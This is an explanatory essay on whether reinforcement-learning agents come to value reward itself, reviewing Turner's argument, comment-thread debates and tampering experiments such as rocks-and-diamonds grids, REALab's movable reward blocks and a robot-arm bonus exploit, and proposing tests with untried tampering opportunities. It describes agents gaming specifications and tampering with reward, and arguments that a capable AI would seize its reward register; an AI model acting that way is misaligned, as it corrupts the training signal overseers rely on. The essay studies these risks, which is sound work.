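# Testing whether reinforcement-learning agents value reward by offering tampering opportunities they have never tried

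## What it would mean for an agent to value reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and feedback. The system acts and receives a score for the result, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The method has produced game-playing programs and walking robots, and AI companies now use it on language models. AI safety researchers disagree about what the trained system ends up pursuing. It might pursue the tasks that got it high scores, or it might pursue the score itself and abandon the tasks if it could get the score without them. One way to find out is to offer the system a means of raising its own score that it understands but has never used, and see whether it abandons the task.

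In this debate, an agent values what it reliably pursues when its aims conflict, whether or not it has feelings.

### A robot, a bin and a button

A robot that tidies a room is an example of an agent. Its camera supplies observations, and a neural network turns each observation into probabilities for the possible next actions (roll forward, grip, let go). That mapping is the robot's policy. An episode is one attempt at tidying the room, from when the robot is switched on until somebody resets the furniture. A supervisor in the corner presses a button whenever a piece of rubbish lands in the bin. Each press, no matter who makes it, adds 1 to the reward signal, the number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken the robot's behaviour.

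After an episode the algorithm changes the network's internal settings, its weights. This is the training update. In the simplest methods, which go by the name of policy gradient, the change for an action at time $t$ depends on the return, the total of the rewards from then on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The weights $\theta$ then change in proportion to $G_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. This makes the action $a_t$ that the robot took in situation $s_t$ more probable in that situation, and the more reward followed, the larger the change. The formula doesn't require the network to represent reward. The reward comes from outside the network and is used to change the weights, and the policy may never observe it.

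After thousands of episodes, the robot clears the room every time, and three descriptions of it fit everything the supervisor has seen. It may do the task through routines that are triggered in the right situations and serve no further aim. It may pursue a correlate of reward, something that accompanied the button press in training, such as rubbish being in the bin, a bare floor, or the clunk of the lid. Or it may pursue the reward signal itself, and fill the bin because that gets the button pressed.

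An agent can learn to pursue something that merely correlates with reward, even when the reward is exactly right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-game experiment in which the agent got reward if and only if it collected a coin. The coin was usually at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent ignored the coin and still ran to the end.

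The usual fix is to train on more varied cases, with the coin in many places, so that pursuing the wrong correlate no longer earns reward. This does not work on an agent that pursues reward itself, because no training case can separate that goal from reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, makes this point about language models and their graders, the programs, models or people whose judgements set a model's score. A model that follows its developers' intentions and a model that follows the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. A model that correctly anticipates the grader will score well on the more varied cases too.

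"Reward itself" is also ambiguous. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes an agent that seeks reward over a whole episode from one that seeks only the return on its current action. It also describes a hypothetical bug that would let an agent overwrite the number used in the weight update while the logged reward stays low. An agent that valued the update number would exploit the bug, while one that valued a high logged reward would not. For the tidying robot, "reward" could mean the press, the figure on the supervisor's display or the value that reaches the algorithm, and an experimenter has to decide which of these the button affects.

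### Gaming the task and tampering with the reward

Specification gaming means earning reward through an unintended solution to the task, without tampering with the reward process. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compares it to a student copying someone else's homework.

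A recent case closely resembles the tidying robot. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or lay a rug over it, and its reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells it does not register as dirty. After 500 episodes, the trained policy laid two rugs, delivered nothing to the bin, and scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor. Osei also ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The one that only covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor, and the one that carried it to the bin averaged 23.9. The sensor and counter worked exactly as Osei built them throughout, but they gave the agent no reason to prefer carrying dirt to the bin, which takes more steps. The mechanism is clear enough, but the trained result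 comes from a single fixed layout, so it provides little evidence about how often such gaming happens.

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces or records the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists parts of that process an agent might tamper with: the human feedback, the observation the reward depends on, the code that computes the reward, and the machine register that holds it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to learn whether its job is to gather rocks or diamonds, but finds that it gets more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction.

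A robot that shoves rubbish under the sofa, where the supervisor will assume it has been tidied away, is gaming the specification. A robot that rolls over and presses the button is tampering. The distinction is less clear when the behaviour affects the agent's inputs. Putting a rug over the dirt leaves the sensor alone, but putting one over the sensor's lens corrupts the observation, which already counts as tampering on the 2018 list. The common phrase "reward hacking" adds to the confusion, because *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses it for both kinds of behaviour, while Bengio and colleagues use it only for specification gaming.

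The difference matters because even frequent specification gaming is weak evidence that an agent values reward. Osei's agent would lay the same rugs if it had learned to pursue cells that register as clean, which is a correlate of reward rather than reward itself.

### A definition by choice

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) defines a reward optimizer by its behaviour. An agent is a reward optimizer if it gets lots of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. For example, a reward optimizer rewarded for eating pizza would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward.

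An episode can end in four ways, depending on whether the robot finishes the task and whether it receives reward. In faultless training, the robot either finishes and gets reward or does not finish and gets none. Turner's definition concerns the choice between the other two outcomes, which are getting reward without finishing and finishing without getting reward. Watching the robot do its ordinary work therefore cannot show whether it fits the definition.

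An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward. Højmark and colleagues define a related notion, reward-seeking, more strictly. A policy is reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader or the reward signal and acts on its beliefs about it. Neither definition distinguishes an agent that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

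Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and alignment, pointed out that "RL agent" sometimes means a policy trained by a reinforcement-learning algorithm and sometimes an agent that maximizes expected reward by construction, such as AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a perfect learner. Dai suggested calling the first an "RL-trained agent" and the second a "reward-maximizer". Using one term for both can make it seem true by definition that training with reward produces an agent that maximizes reward, when that claim has to be argued for or tested.

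### Whether training produces a reward optimizer

Turner's essay argued that training an agent with reward does not, in general, make it value reward. On this account, reward is a tool that shapes the network, and Turner proposes calling it a "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting pleasure. While a robot carries a bottle to the bin, its network is processing bottles, distances and bins. When someone presses the reward button, the update strengthens the processing that led to the act, which is about rubbish. It would strengthen processing about reward only if that processing were already active. To the objection that a robot might happen to think about reward early in training, Turner replies that if the walls were blue whenever the robot succeeded, nobody would expect it to end up acting for the sake of blue walls.

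Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. It can then foresee that pressing the button would make it press more often, but nothing in its history has made it want that. If it has come to pursue tidiness, it has a reason not to press, because a robot that keeps pressing the button leaves the floor dirty.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce an agent that values reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that optimize for it. Training that selects for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object around, an agent that heads for red things scores as well as one that heads for reward. Theorems that guarantee convergence to a reward-maximizing policy rely on conditions that, on Turner's reading, fail outside toy settings. Under such a guarantee,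 an agent would have to cross the world for a drug it had never taken if the drug gave enough reward.

Turner limited the thesis to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a learned model of the world. Turner also expected trained agents to have weaker, secondary values around reward, and conceded that most people would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. The essay left open what happens when training starts from a language model, which has already been trained on text about reward. Turner has since grown less sceptical for that reason.

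Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, replied in the comments under the essay that in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy of choosing actions for their expected reward will tend to outscore a policy of trying to complete the task. Christiano argued that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, should therefore select the reward-seeking policy over time. The red-object reply holds only if reward and task match perfectly, which Christiano considers an extremely strong condition. If the supervisor wrongly presses the button for one piece of rubbish in fifty that is merely out of sight, a robot that pursues the button will take that easy point while a robot that pursues tidiness will not, and the updates will slightly favour the button-pursuing robot each time. Lukas Finnveden added that a model rated by people can almost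 always do a little better by working out which action will get the highest rating.

Turner answered that an outcome's higher score is a reason to expect it but doesn't show how updates would produce it, since an agent learns only from experience it has had. Turner imagined an agent that was trained with a reward of 1 for each raspberry and now meets a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that getting the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, it can stay out of the maze, and then no update ever pushes it to enter. Jacob Cannell found this combination bizarre, because an agent able to predict its own future updates could also predict the larger reward, and a sensible planning agent would go and get it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern likewise considered reward the target for a broad range of algorithms. Steve Byrnes took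 a position in between, that after early episodes in which task and reward always coincide, an agent might come to like the task, the reward or both, and that it is hard to predict which.

The outcome of this debate depends on how often reward differs from success at the task, and on whether the agent's behavior ever allows that difference to affect the updates. Both vary from one training run to another, so neither question has a general answer.

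Bengio and colleagues start instead with the policy that would earn the most reward. In textbook theory, the reward mechanism is outside the agent's environment, where no action can affect it. But for an agent that can operate computers, the machine that stores the reward value is part of the environment. An agent that fulfils requests receives reward when it succeeds, whereas one that controls the memory location holding the reward value can give itself the maximum, $r_{\max}$, at every step. In the notation above, its return is then $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which no policy can beat. So under assumptions that Bengio and colleagues call mild, the best policy by long-run expected reward is one that tampers.

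This result comes from *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which also argues that an agent that receives a large reward when people are satisfied may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because every press of the supervisor's button fits both that explanation and the intended one, that something else in the world satisfied them.

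Bengio and colleagues apply the argument explicitly to an AI that never tampered in training. They compare it to a bear cub that does tricks for fish and grows into a grizzly that can take the fish from the trainer's hands. An AI that understood computing well enough could look back on its training, recognise that a value in memory went up in every case, and act on that once it had the opportunity. They regard this as the only correct way for the AI to generalise.

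The argument is hard to fault as a claim about which policy scores best, so long as nobody can stop the tampering. Turner disputes that training reaches that policy. Bengio and colleagues assume that a trained agent keeps trying to maximize the rewards it anticipates. A bear wants the fish before any training begins, but nobody has established that the robot wants reward.

Suppose the robot has learned what the button does, has never pressed it, and finds the supervisor's chair empty. It should go on tidying if training has left it pursuing tidiness, and head for the button if training has left it pursuing reward. The training records can't show which aim it has, because both produced the same behaviour in training. The robot's own account can't settle the question either, and nor can the reasoning a language model writes out before acting. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act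 on its beliefs about the grader without articulating them, so the evidence has to come from what the robot chooses. The robot must also never have earned reward by pressing the button, because an update directly strengthens only what the agent has done, and a robot rewarded for earlier presses might press again out of habit.

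## Why tampering that was rewarded in training does not settle the question

Suppose the supervisor leaves the reward button within reach of the tidying robot during training. The robot accidentally hits the button with its elbow, and the reward signal jumps. After some weeks of further training, it spends whole episodes leaning on the button instead of tidying. An agent that valued reward would do this, but so would a robot with no aims at all, because the algorithm strengthened whatever movement came before the jump.

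Habit would be enough to explain why the robot presses the button, if seeing the button now triggers the movement. Or the robot may have come to want the button down for its own sake, and will push a chair aside to reach it. Or it may want reward, and press the button because that raises the reward signal. All three explanations predict that the robot will press more and tidy less, so watching more presses would not help to choose between them. Moving the button to another wall would defeat a crude habit, but the robot would go and find the button whether it wanted the button down or wanted reward.

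In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner, too, accepts that an AI that hits the button while exploring early in training would then hit it more often. He advises keeping the button away until the AI can model the effects of pressing it, much as parents should keep cocaine out of the crib. Turner also told a commenter, Charlie Steiner, that an agent that finds the button early will come to value pressing it, "or some correlate thereof". Since both sides of the dispute predict the behaviour, observing it cannot favour either.

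### What one press does to the policy

A very small policy is enough to show how the strengthening works. Let the robot make one choice per episode, and let it hold a score $h_b$ for each option $b$. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(b) = \frac{e^{h_b}}{\sum_c e^{h_c}}$$

A policy-gradient update moves each score in proportion to the slope of $\log \pi(a)$, where $a$ is the option the robot actually took. Since $\log \pi(a) = h_a - \log \sum_c e^{h_c}$, the slope with respect to $h_b$ is 1 if $a = b$ and 0 otherwise, minus $\pi(b)$. Implementations usually subtract a baseline $B$, roughly the reward the robot has been getting, so that only better-than-usual results strengthen an action. With step size $\alpha$ and reward $R$, the change is

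$$\Delta h_b = \alpha\,(R - B)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a=b] - \pi(b)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the robot chose $b$ and 0 if it did not. $R$ is what the chosen option earned. What the other options would have earned appears nowhere in the formula. While the robot tidies, the updates are the same whether the button would pay 10 or 10,000.

Take some invented numbers. The robot starts with a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the button over tidying, and trains for 100,000 episodes. If nothing moves that chance in the meantime, the probability of even one press is

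$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. In nine training runs out of ten, then, the robot never touches the button. The button's score still drifts slightly in those runs, because the probabilities have to sum to 1. At a step size of 0.1, an episode of tidying that beats the baseline by 1 lowers the button's score by one ten-millionth, and an episode that falls short by 1 raises it by the same amount. Even if all 100,000 episodes pushed the same way, the total would be 0.01, and it would have nothing to do with what the button does.

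Now suppose that in another run the robot does press the button, and the press earns 10 against a baseline of 1. The button's score rises by $0.1 \times 9 \times (1 - 10^{-6})$, or about 0.9. Tidying is the only alternative, so its score falls by about 0.9, and the odds of pressing go up by a factor of $e^{1.8}$, roughly six. The odds are still only six in a million, so the robot would take about 165,000 more episodes, on average, to press again. But each press shortens the average wait for the next one, to 27,000 episodes, then 4,500, then 750. If tidying still earns exactly 1 and the baseline stays at 1, the eighth press raises the probability above one half.

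This policy consists of two numbers and represents neither reward nor the button, yet it ends up abandoning the task for reward nearly every time. Judged on this one choice, it would pass for a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. But the word "reliably" in Turner's definition should disqualify it, because the policy has no score for a different way to raise the robot's reward signal, such as a second button on the supervisor's desk.

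The one-in-a-million figure is arbitrary, and the chance that an agent stumbles on tampering depends on how close tampering is to its task. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, a paper on a simulator for studying tampering, point out that accidental tampering is hard to avoid when the feedback mechanism is made of things the agent must handle to do its job. They add that an agent that issues high-level instructions may be a single action away from tampering that would look complicated as a series of small movements. Daniel Filan, commenting on Turner's essay, thought that training in a complicated environment would reinforce trying new things. So an experimenter who wants an agent that has never tampered can't rely on tampering being improbable at the start, and has to check the training logs or remove the button.

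### Whether training can strengthen what the agent never did

Several commenters on *Reward is not the optimization target* argued about whether training can make an agent want to tamper with its reward if it never does so. Wei Dai imagined an agent that receives its own reward as an input. If the agent were curious, it would notice that the reward changes with its behaviour, and might at some point consider trying to increase it. Suppose it decides that this would be a bad idea. Dai argued that a slight change to the network that made the opposite decision more probable would raise future reward, so there is a fairly obvious gradient, or direction of improvement, towards becoming a reward maximizer.

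Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner fed into the essay, replied that no gradient points towards the answer "good" if the agent never tries it. Some other kind of optimizer might look ahead and find that answer, but policy gradient does not. Matthew Gray, who comments as Vaniver, was not convinced. Gray pictured a network in which a single weight sets how strongly the policy pursues reward, and expected the gradient to push that weight up. But Gray granted that the agent would not learn from this which untried actions bring reward.

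The formula that Turner quotes elsewhere in the thread helps to locate the disagreement:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\Big]$$

$J$ is the expected return, and $\tau$ is a trajectory, one run of situations and actions drawn from the policy. The expectation covers every trajectory the policy could produce, weighted by its probability, including those in which the robot goes for the button. In the invented example, the exact gradient therefore favours pressing by about nine ten-millionths of a point per episode. But a training run uses only the trajectories it samples, and in those the push toward pressing is 0.9 of a point once in a million episodes and almost zero otherwise. Pope's claim is right about these sampled updates, at least for a policy with a separate score for each option.

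Oliver Sourbut guessed that Pope meant that the gradient would push towards reward if exploration were unlimited. With real exploration, a method that does not plan ahead cannot reinforce an action the agent has never tried, "except as a side effect of generalisation by function approximation". Function approximation means using one network for all situations and actions, instead of a table with a separate entry for each. Sourbut also doubted that such simple methods will be the ones that lead to very capable systems, and mentioned DeepMind's game-playing programs, which search ahead with a model.

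The exception matters a great deal, as a slightly more complex toy robot shows. Its network scores each option on two features, whether the floor will be tidier ($x_1$) and whether the button will go down ($x_2$). The score is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with both weights starting at zero. During training the robot can't reach the button, so it can only tidy or stand idle. Tidying has features (1, 1), because the supervisor presses the button whenever the robot succeeds, and idling has (0, 0). Each successful episode raises both weights by the same amount, so they end training equal, at some positive value $w$.

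Then the supervisor goes home and leaves the button on a low table. Pressing it without tidying has features (0, 1) and scores $w$. The robot has never done this, and no update directly strengthened it, but pressing the button already scores higher than standing idle. The robot is exactly indifferent between Turner's two outcomes, reward without the task and the task without reward.

Small changes to the network break the tie. If the second feature takes the value 2 when the button goes down, its weight grows twice as fast and counts for twice as much, so pressing alone scores four times as high as tidying alone. If the network has no feature for the button, pressing scores zero, the same as idling. All three robots learn to tidy from the same rewards, but their networks represented different things when the rewards arrived, and the training record doesn't show this difference. In a real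 network, the shared features are harder to identify. The relevant quantity is the overlap between the weight changes that would favour one action and those that would favour another. A footnote to Turner's essay discusses this overlap under its technical name, the neural tangent kernel.

Turner replied to Gray that simpler motives, learned earlier, may leave too little gradient for a concern with reward to grow, an effect Turner calls gradient starvation. An agent that already grabs and licks any lollipop it sees gets its reward without first thinking about reward. Suppose the toy robot develops the button feature only once it already tidies in 999 of 1,000 episodes. The last bracket of the update is then 0.001 and the baseline nearly equals the reward, so the new weight hardly changes.

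Gray thought this was a real reason but a contingent one, since somebody could presumably design a training schedule that does encourage caring about reward, and somebody will try. Turner mostly expected no reward-directed structure to be present for training to work on, but conceded that if one was there, Turner expected it to favour rewarded actions and gain substantial influence as training reinforced it. They still disagree about what a network contains when the rewards arrive, which the formula can't settle.

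An untried opportunity gives evidence on this point. If the button stays out of reach throughout training, the term $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is zero in every episode, so training cannot directly strengthen the press. If the robot later leaves its work to press the button, its preference must have come from weights that training adjusted while reinforcing other actions, or have existed before training began. The test measures Sourbut's bracketed exception, which is how far the things that training strengthened during honest work carry over to a means of getting reward that the agent has never used. The carry-over need not be a desire for reward. The toy robot saw the button go down every time it succeeded, so the button's movement is another correlate it might have learned to pursue, and a good test has to deal with that as well.

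An experiment that Steiner proposed in the same thread shows how easy it is to miss this when designing a test. An agent does a simple task near its starting point on a grid. Later in the episode, an automatic system elsewhere on the grid sets a pattern of buttons, and the final pattern determines the reward. In 99% of episodes the system sets the buttons so that the reward matches the agent's success at the task, and in 1% it sets them to give a random reward. Steiner predicted that an ordinary policy-gradient agent would learn the task but never learn to manipulate the buttons, as long as pressing them carelessly was likely to greatly reduce its reward. If careless pressing was harmless, Steiner expected a sizeable fraction of such agents to learn to manipulate them. Steiner also expected agents that plan with a model or explore deliberately to learn this more often.

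Steiner proposed betting on this, but Turner replied that the predictions sounded much like Turner's own, which left little to bet about. The experiment remained a proposal in that thread. Every agent that mastered the buttons would have done it by earning reward from them, so the experiment would compare how well different algorithms explore.

### Rocks, diamonds and movable blocks

Researchers have trained agents that tamper. For these agents too, the question is whether they could tamper during training and whether doing so raised the reward they learned from.

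In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a DeepMind experiment in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area. The reward function is also on the grid, written in words that the agent can push, an idea from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Because there are more rocks than diamonds, the agent gets the most reward by pushing the reward word so that rocks are rewarded, and then collecting rocks. The standard agent "quickly discovers" that tampering brings more reward.

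The accompanying paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version of the grid with switches in place of words. The reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each $\Theta$ is either +1 or −1 and flips when the agent stands on its tile. Visiting the user's tile resets both to the values the user intends. The policy that earns the most reward sets both to +1 and collects everything.

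The words were on the grid during training, and the agent learned from the altered reward. Its trips to the reward word could therefore have the same cause as the eighth press in the invented example. The result is consistent with a desire for reward but can be explained without one.

The experiment compared the standard agent with one designed to judge its options by the current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing that function. This second agent learned separate value estimates for rocks and diamonds, and followed whichever set the current words selected. The standard agent collected more reward, but the second agent was much better at collecting diamonds. The result is useful to agent designers because it shows which training objectives encourage tampering, but the experiment was not designed to test whether agents value reward.

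The paper uses "RL agent" for what Wei Dai called a reward-maximizer. It focuses "solely on outer alignment", meaning what the training process favours, and leaves aside what the trained network pursues. Its central claim is that a standard agent may have an "instrumental goal" to tamper, but its definition of that phrase requires only that the agent can cause an event that increases its observed reward. The two-number policy meets that definition as soon as the button is within reach. The paper also accepts that agents may come to exploit opportunities to tamper without advanced causal reasoning, and cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often precedes comprehension.

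The simulator that Kumar and colleagues built makes tampering even easier to find, because it has no protected channel for reward. The agent reads its reward from the positions of two blocks in its room, which it can pick up. In one task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 sits behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The agent that learned from reward ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off. Kumar and colleagues call this expected, because moving the blocks changed the reading far more than any apple did.

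Two other agents learned in the same task from other kinds of feedback. One imitated a demonstrator and left the blocks alone. The other learned from ratings of its individual actions, which it also read from a block. It mostly gathered apples, but picked up the block whenever an apple brought it right beside it. All three did what their feedback favoured, so the comparison helps show how feedback affects behaviour, and it serves the simulator's stated purpose as a "unit test" for tampering incentives in agent designs. On motive, Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working. They at least knew how their agents had been trained, which outsiders may not know about a language model.

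*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) reused the rocks-and-diamonds grid. Its agents first practised on a grid without the switch, then continued learning on one with it. In this version, the switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while the experimenters' measure of success still counts only diamonds as good. The ordinary learner learned to use the switch. The practice grid had to omit the switch because random exploration quickly finds the exploits in these grids.

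A simulated robot arm in the same study resembles the story of the elbow and the button. The arm's task is to reach a target that moves from episode to episode. If its tip stays inside one small region for 15 steps in a row, it gets a bonus of 50, as if it were holding down a hidden button. Random movement almost never does this. But the target eventually falls inside the region, the arm goes there because that is its task, and it gets the bonus. Opryshko and colleagues report that the ordinary learner consistently discovers the exploit this way. The arm can't be returning because it sees a button, since its observations give its joint angles and speeds and the target's position, and nothing in them marks the button.

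Another comparison in the study isolates the effect of the bonus. In one variant, the agent went on learning with the exploit in place and all its experience kept. But it learned from rewards predicted by a model fitted during the practice phase, not from the rewards it received, so the bonus never entered its updates. By the study's measure of success, this variant did as well as agents trained on the true objective in five of seven tasks, including the rocks-and-diamonds grid and the robot arm. The exceptions were a task in which the fitted model predicted reward badly and one in which a bucket made every cell look like a watered tomato. The agents in this study estimate the return from each action and favour high estimates, so the softmax arithmetic does not apply exactly. But in the grid and the arm, they still learned the exploit only when the bonus entered their updates, and otherwise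 kept to the task.

The study also included a policy that stopped learning after the practice phase and was then placed in the full grid. This policy had never used the switch, so the switch was an untried opportunity. Opryshko and colleagues used the policy only as a performance baseline. If it did not use the switch, that would be little evidence of what it valued, because the practice grid had no switch and the policy could not have learned what one does.

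## Ways to build an opportunity the agent has never tried

An experimenter can create an untried opportunity by changing the reward that the agent sees, by keeping a reward button out of reach until the test, or by letting the agent practise some ways of manipulating reward and then offering it a different one. These designs suit different questions, and what each can show also depends on how closely reward matched the task in training.

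### Changing the reward the agent sees

Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposed giving the agent a "reward side-channel", so that each observation includes the reward from the previous step. After training, the experimenter alters the displayed reward and measures how far the agent keeps pursuing the original reward rather than switching to the new one.

For the tidying robot, the display could be a panel on the wall. Throughout training, the panel shows 1 after the robot drops a bottle in the bin. During the test, it shows 0 for bottles and 1 whenever the robot puts a cushion on the sofa.

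Hubinger wanted to know whether training writes the goal into an agent's weights, which he calls internalization, or produces an agent that looks to its surroundings to find out what to pursue, which he calls modeling. In the comments under the proposal, he predicted that an agent that had purely internalized its goal would either keep succeeding at the old reward and fail at the new one, like a robot that keeps binning bottles, or do badly at both. An agent that purely modeled its goal would fail at the old reward and succeed at the new one, which he thought was the interesting case. A robot of this kind would read its goal off the wall and switch from bottles to cushions.

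If the agent does badly at both, the result is hard to interpret, because an unfamiliar input can disrupt a network whatever its goal is. The proposal includes two comparison agents that help with this. The first trains without ever seeing its reward. If it copes with the test room and the agent with the panel fails, the altered panel caused the failure. The second sees, before it acts, the reward that each available action would bring on the next step. It should find following the display easiest, because picking the largest number is a workable policy wherever rewards come promptly. If even this agent ignored altered numbers, an agent that sees only past rewards would be unlikely to follow them.

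Hubinger also suggested adding noise to the display, or passing the reward through a randomly initialized neural network before displaying it. The network's output may still carry information about reward, but a higher output no longer has to mean more reward, so an agent that uses the output must have learned what it stands for.

He specified that the agent should have a memory, in the form of an LSTM (a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step) or a transformer, so that it can keep track of its reward over many steps. An example from Gwern, who credits it to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, illustrates why memory matters. A network chooses between two levers, where the left gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. The simplest network takes no input, and policy-gradient training teaches it to pull the left lever every time. Then training stops and the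 levers swap rewards. The network keeps pulling left indefinitely because it receives no information about the swap. If training resumes, the network slowly unlearns the old lever and learns the new one, and it must repeat this after every later swap.

Gwern's other network is recurrent and receives the history of its rewards. It trains by the same algorithm, through many swaps. When the levers swap again after training, this network pulls the wrong one perhaps five times and then changes over, with its weights frozen. In effect it has learned to estimate the chance that a swap has occurred. Some invented numbers show why it might wait for five failures. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and that the odds of a swap having just happened start at 1 to 1,000. A pull that pays nothing is four times as likely on the bad lever as on the good one, so each failure multiplies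 the odds by four:

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 4^4 = 0.256 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{1000} \times 4^5 = 1.024$$

After four failures the network should stay where it is, and after five it should switch.

The network without inputs is an extreme version of Hubinger's agent without a display. It cannot see the panel, so altering the panel does not change its behavior. It keeps choosing the old lever because it has no inputs, which is no evidence about goals in general. The experimenter also has to freeze the weights during the test. Gwern points out that a large enough network that kept training through many swaps might learn to use the weight updates as its memory, and would then respond to changed rewards without any display.

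Gwern offered the recurrent network as a counterexample to Turner because a model-free algorithm that represents neither reward nor an environment had produced an agent that responds flexibly to reward. But Gwern also noted that a one-line rule could replace this network, roughly "repeat the last choice if recent rewards add up to enough, otherwise switch". The rule would follow an altered panel just as well, so a very simple agent can pass Hubinger's test for modeling.

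Researchers have long trained agents of the kind this test needs. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reports six experiments with recurrent agents that received their last reward and last action as inputs, four of them on lever-pulling problems. Neuroscientists who use such agents as a model of the brain have also come close to running the test. They fed a recurrent network its reward prediction error, the gap between the reward it received and the reward it expected. Then, with the weights frozen, they raised or lowered that input after pulls of one lever. The network's preference for the lever rose or fell accordingly, much as animals' preferences had when experimenters stimulated or blocked dopamine. A false reading can therefore steer a trained network. However, the simulation included none of Hubinger's comparison conditions and was not designed to test whether the network had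 a goal of its own that the false reading had to overcome. No one seems to have published a run of his full design.

An agent with a display and a memory may still ignore the display. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when this is the better policy. Their agents chose between a lever that always paid 0 and a lever whose average payoff $\mu$ was fixed for each episode and drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Individual payoffs varied around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. The chance that the uncertain lever was the better one is

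$$P(\mu > 0) = 1 - \Phi(1/\sigma_p)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That comes to about 2% when $\sigma_p$ is 0.5 and about 31% when it is 2. When the chance is small, trying the uncertain lever wastes pulls. When $\sigma_l$ is large or the episode is short, the agent can't learn enough from its rewards to profit from them. In both cases the best policy is to take the safe lever every time, and the recurrent agents that Lange and Sprekeler trained under such conditions did that even in tests where the other lever was better.

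The line between the two policies was sharp. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different random starting points on a problem just inside the region where learning is worthwhile. Some never touched the uncertain lever, while others explored it and learned. The robot is in a similar position. If only bottles ever earn reward, the panel adds no information to what the robot can see in the bin, and nothing in training favors using the panel to make choices. The robot would then look like an agent with an internalized goal. To give modeling a chance to develop, the experimenter would have to vary which objects earn reward from episode to episode, and should train many networks before drawing a conclusion.

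The result still wouldn't show why the robot switched to cushions. A robot that cares only about doing what the supervisor wants might switch because it reads the panel to find out what that is. The design also gives the robot no chance to tamper, since the experimenter does all the tampering. The experimenter could give it one by adding a knob that turns up the panel's reading. The robot must never have touched the knob in training, and turning it must mean leaving the rubbish where it is.

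### Keeping a button away until the test

*Reward is not the optimization target* advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can model the effects of pressing it. Turner meant this as a precaution, but it also describes most of an experiment. A robot learns to tidy while its supervisor gives rewards from another room. The robot never reaches the button, so it never earns a reward by pressing it. The experimenter teaches it what the button does without rewarding it for pressing. In the test, the button is on a low table, and the robot has time to press it or clear the room, but not both.

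This asks more of the agent than a lever problem does. Gwern remarks that a person who is told the cheese has moved can go straight to the new place, whereas a mouse needs at least a few trials. A robot that could only learn about the button by pressing it would be useless for this test. An agent trained without a built-in planner may still have the necessary ability. In the neuroscientists' simulations, after a recurrent network experienced a change in one target's payoff, it immediately revised its prediction for the other target, which it had not tried since the change. But that network had practised on many such reversals, whereas the robot has never pressed the button.

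The experimenter must also decide whether the robot sees the supervisor press the button during training. Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* discusses how one might deliberately make a future AI want a button pressed. The AI needs to see the presses, for instance on a video feed, so that the sight reliably comes just before each reward and becomes motivating in itself. As with the toy robot, that would contaminate the test, because the robot might press the button even if somebody had cut the wire. The test is cleaner if the experimenter hides the supervisor's hand and has the robot learn about the button separately.

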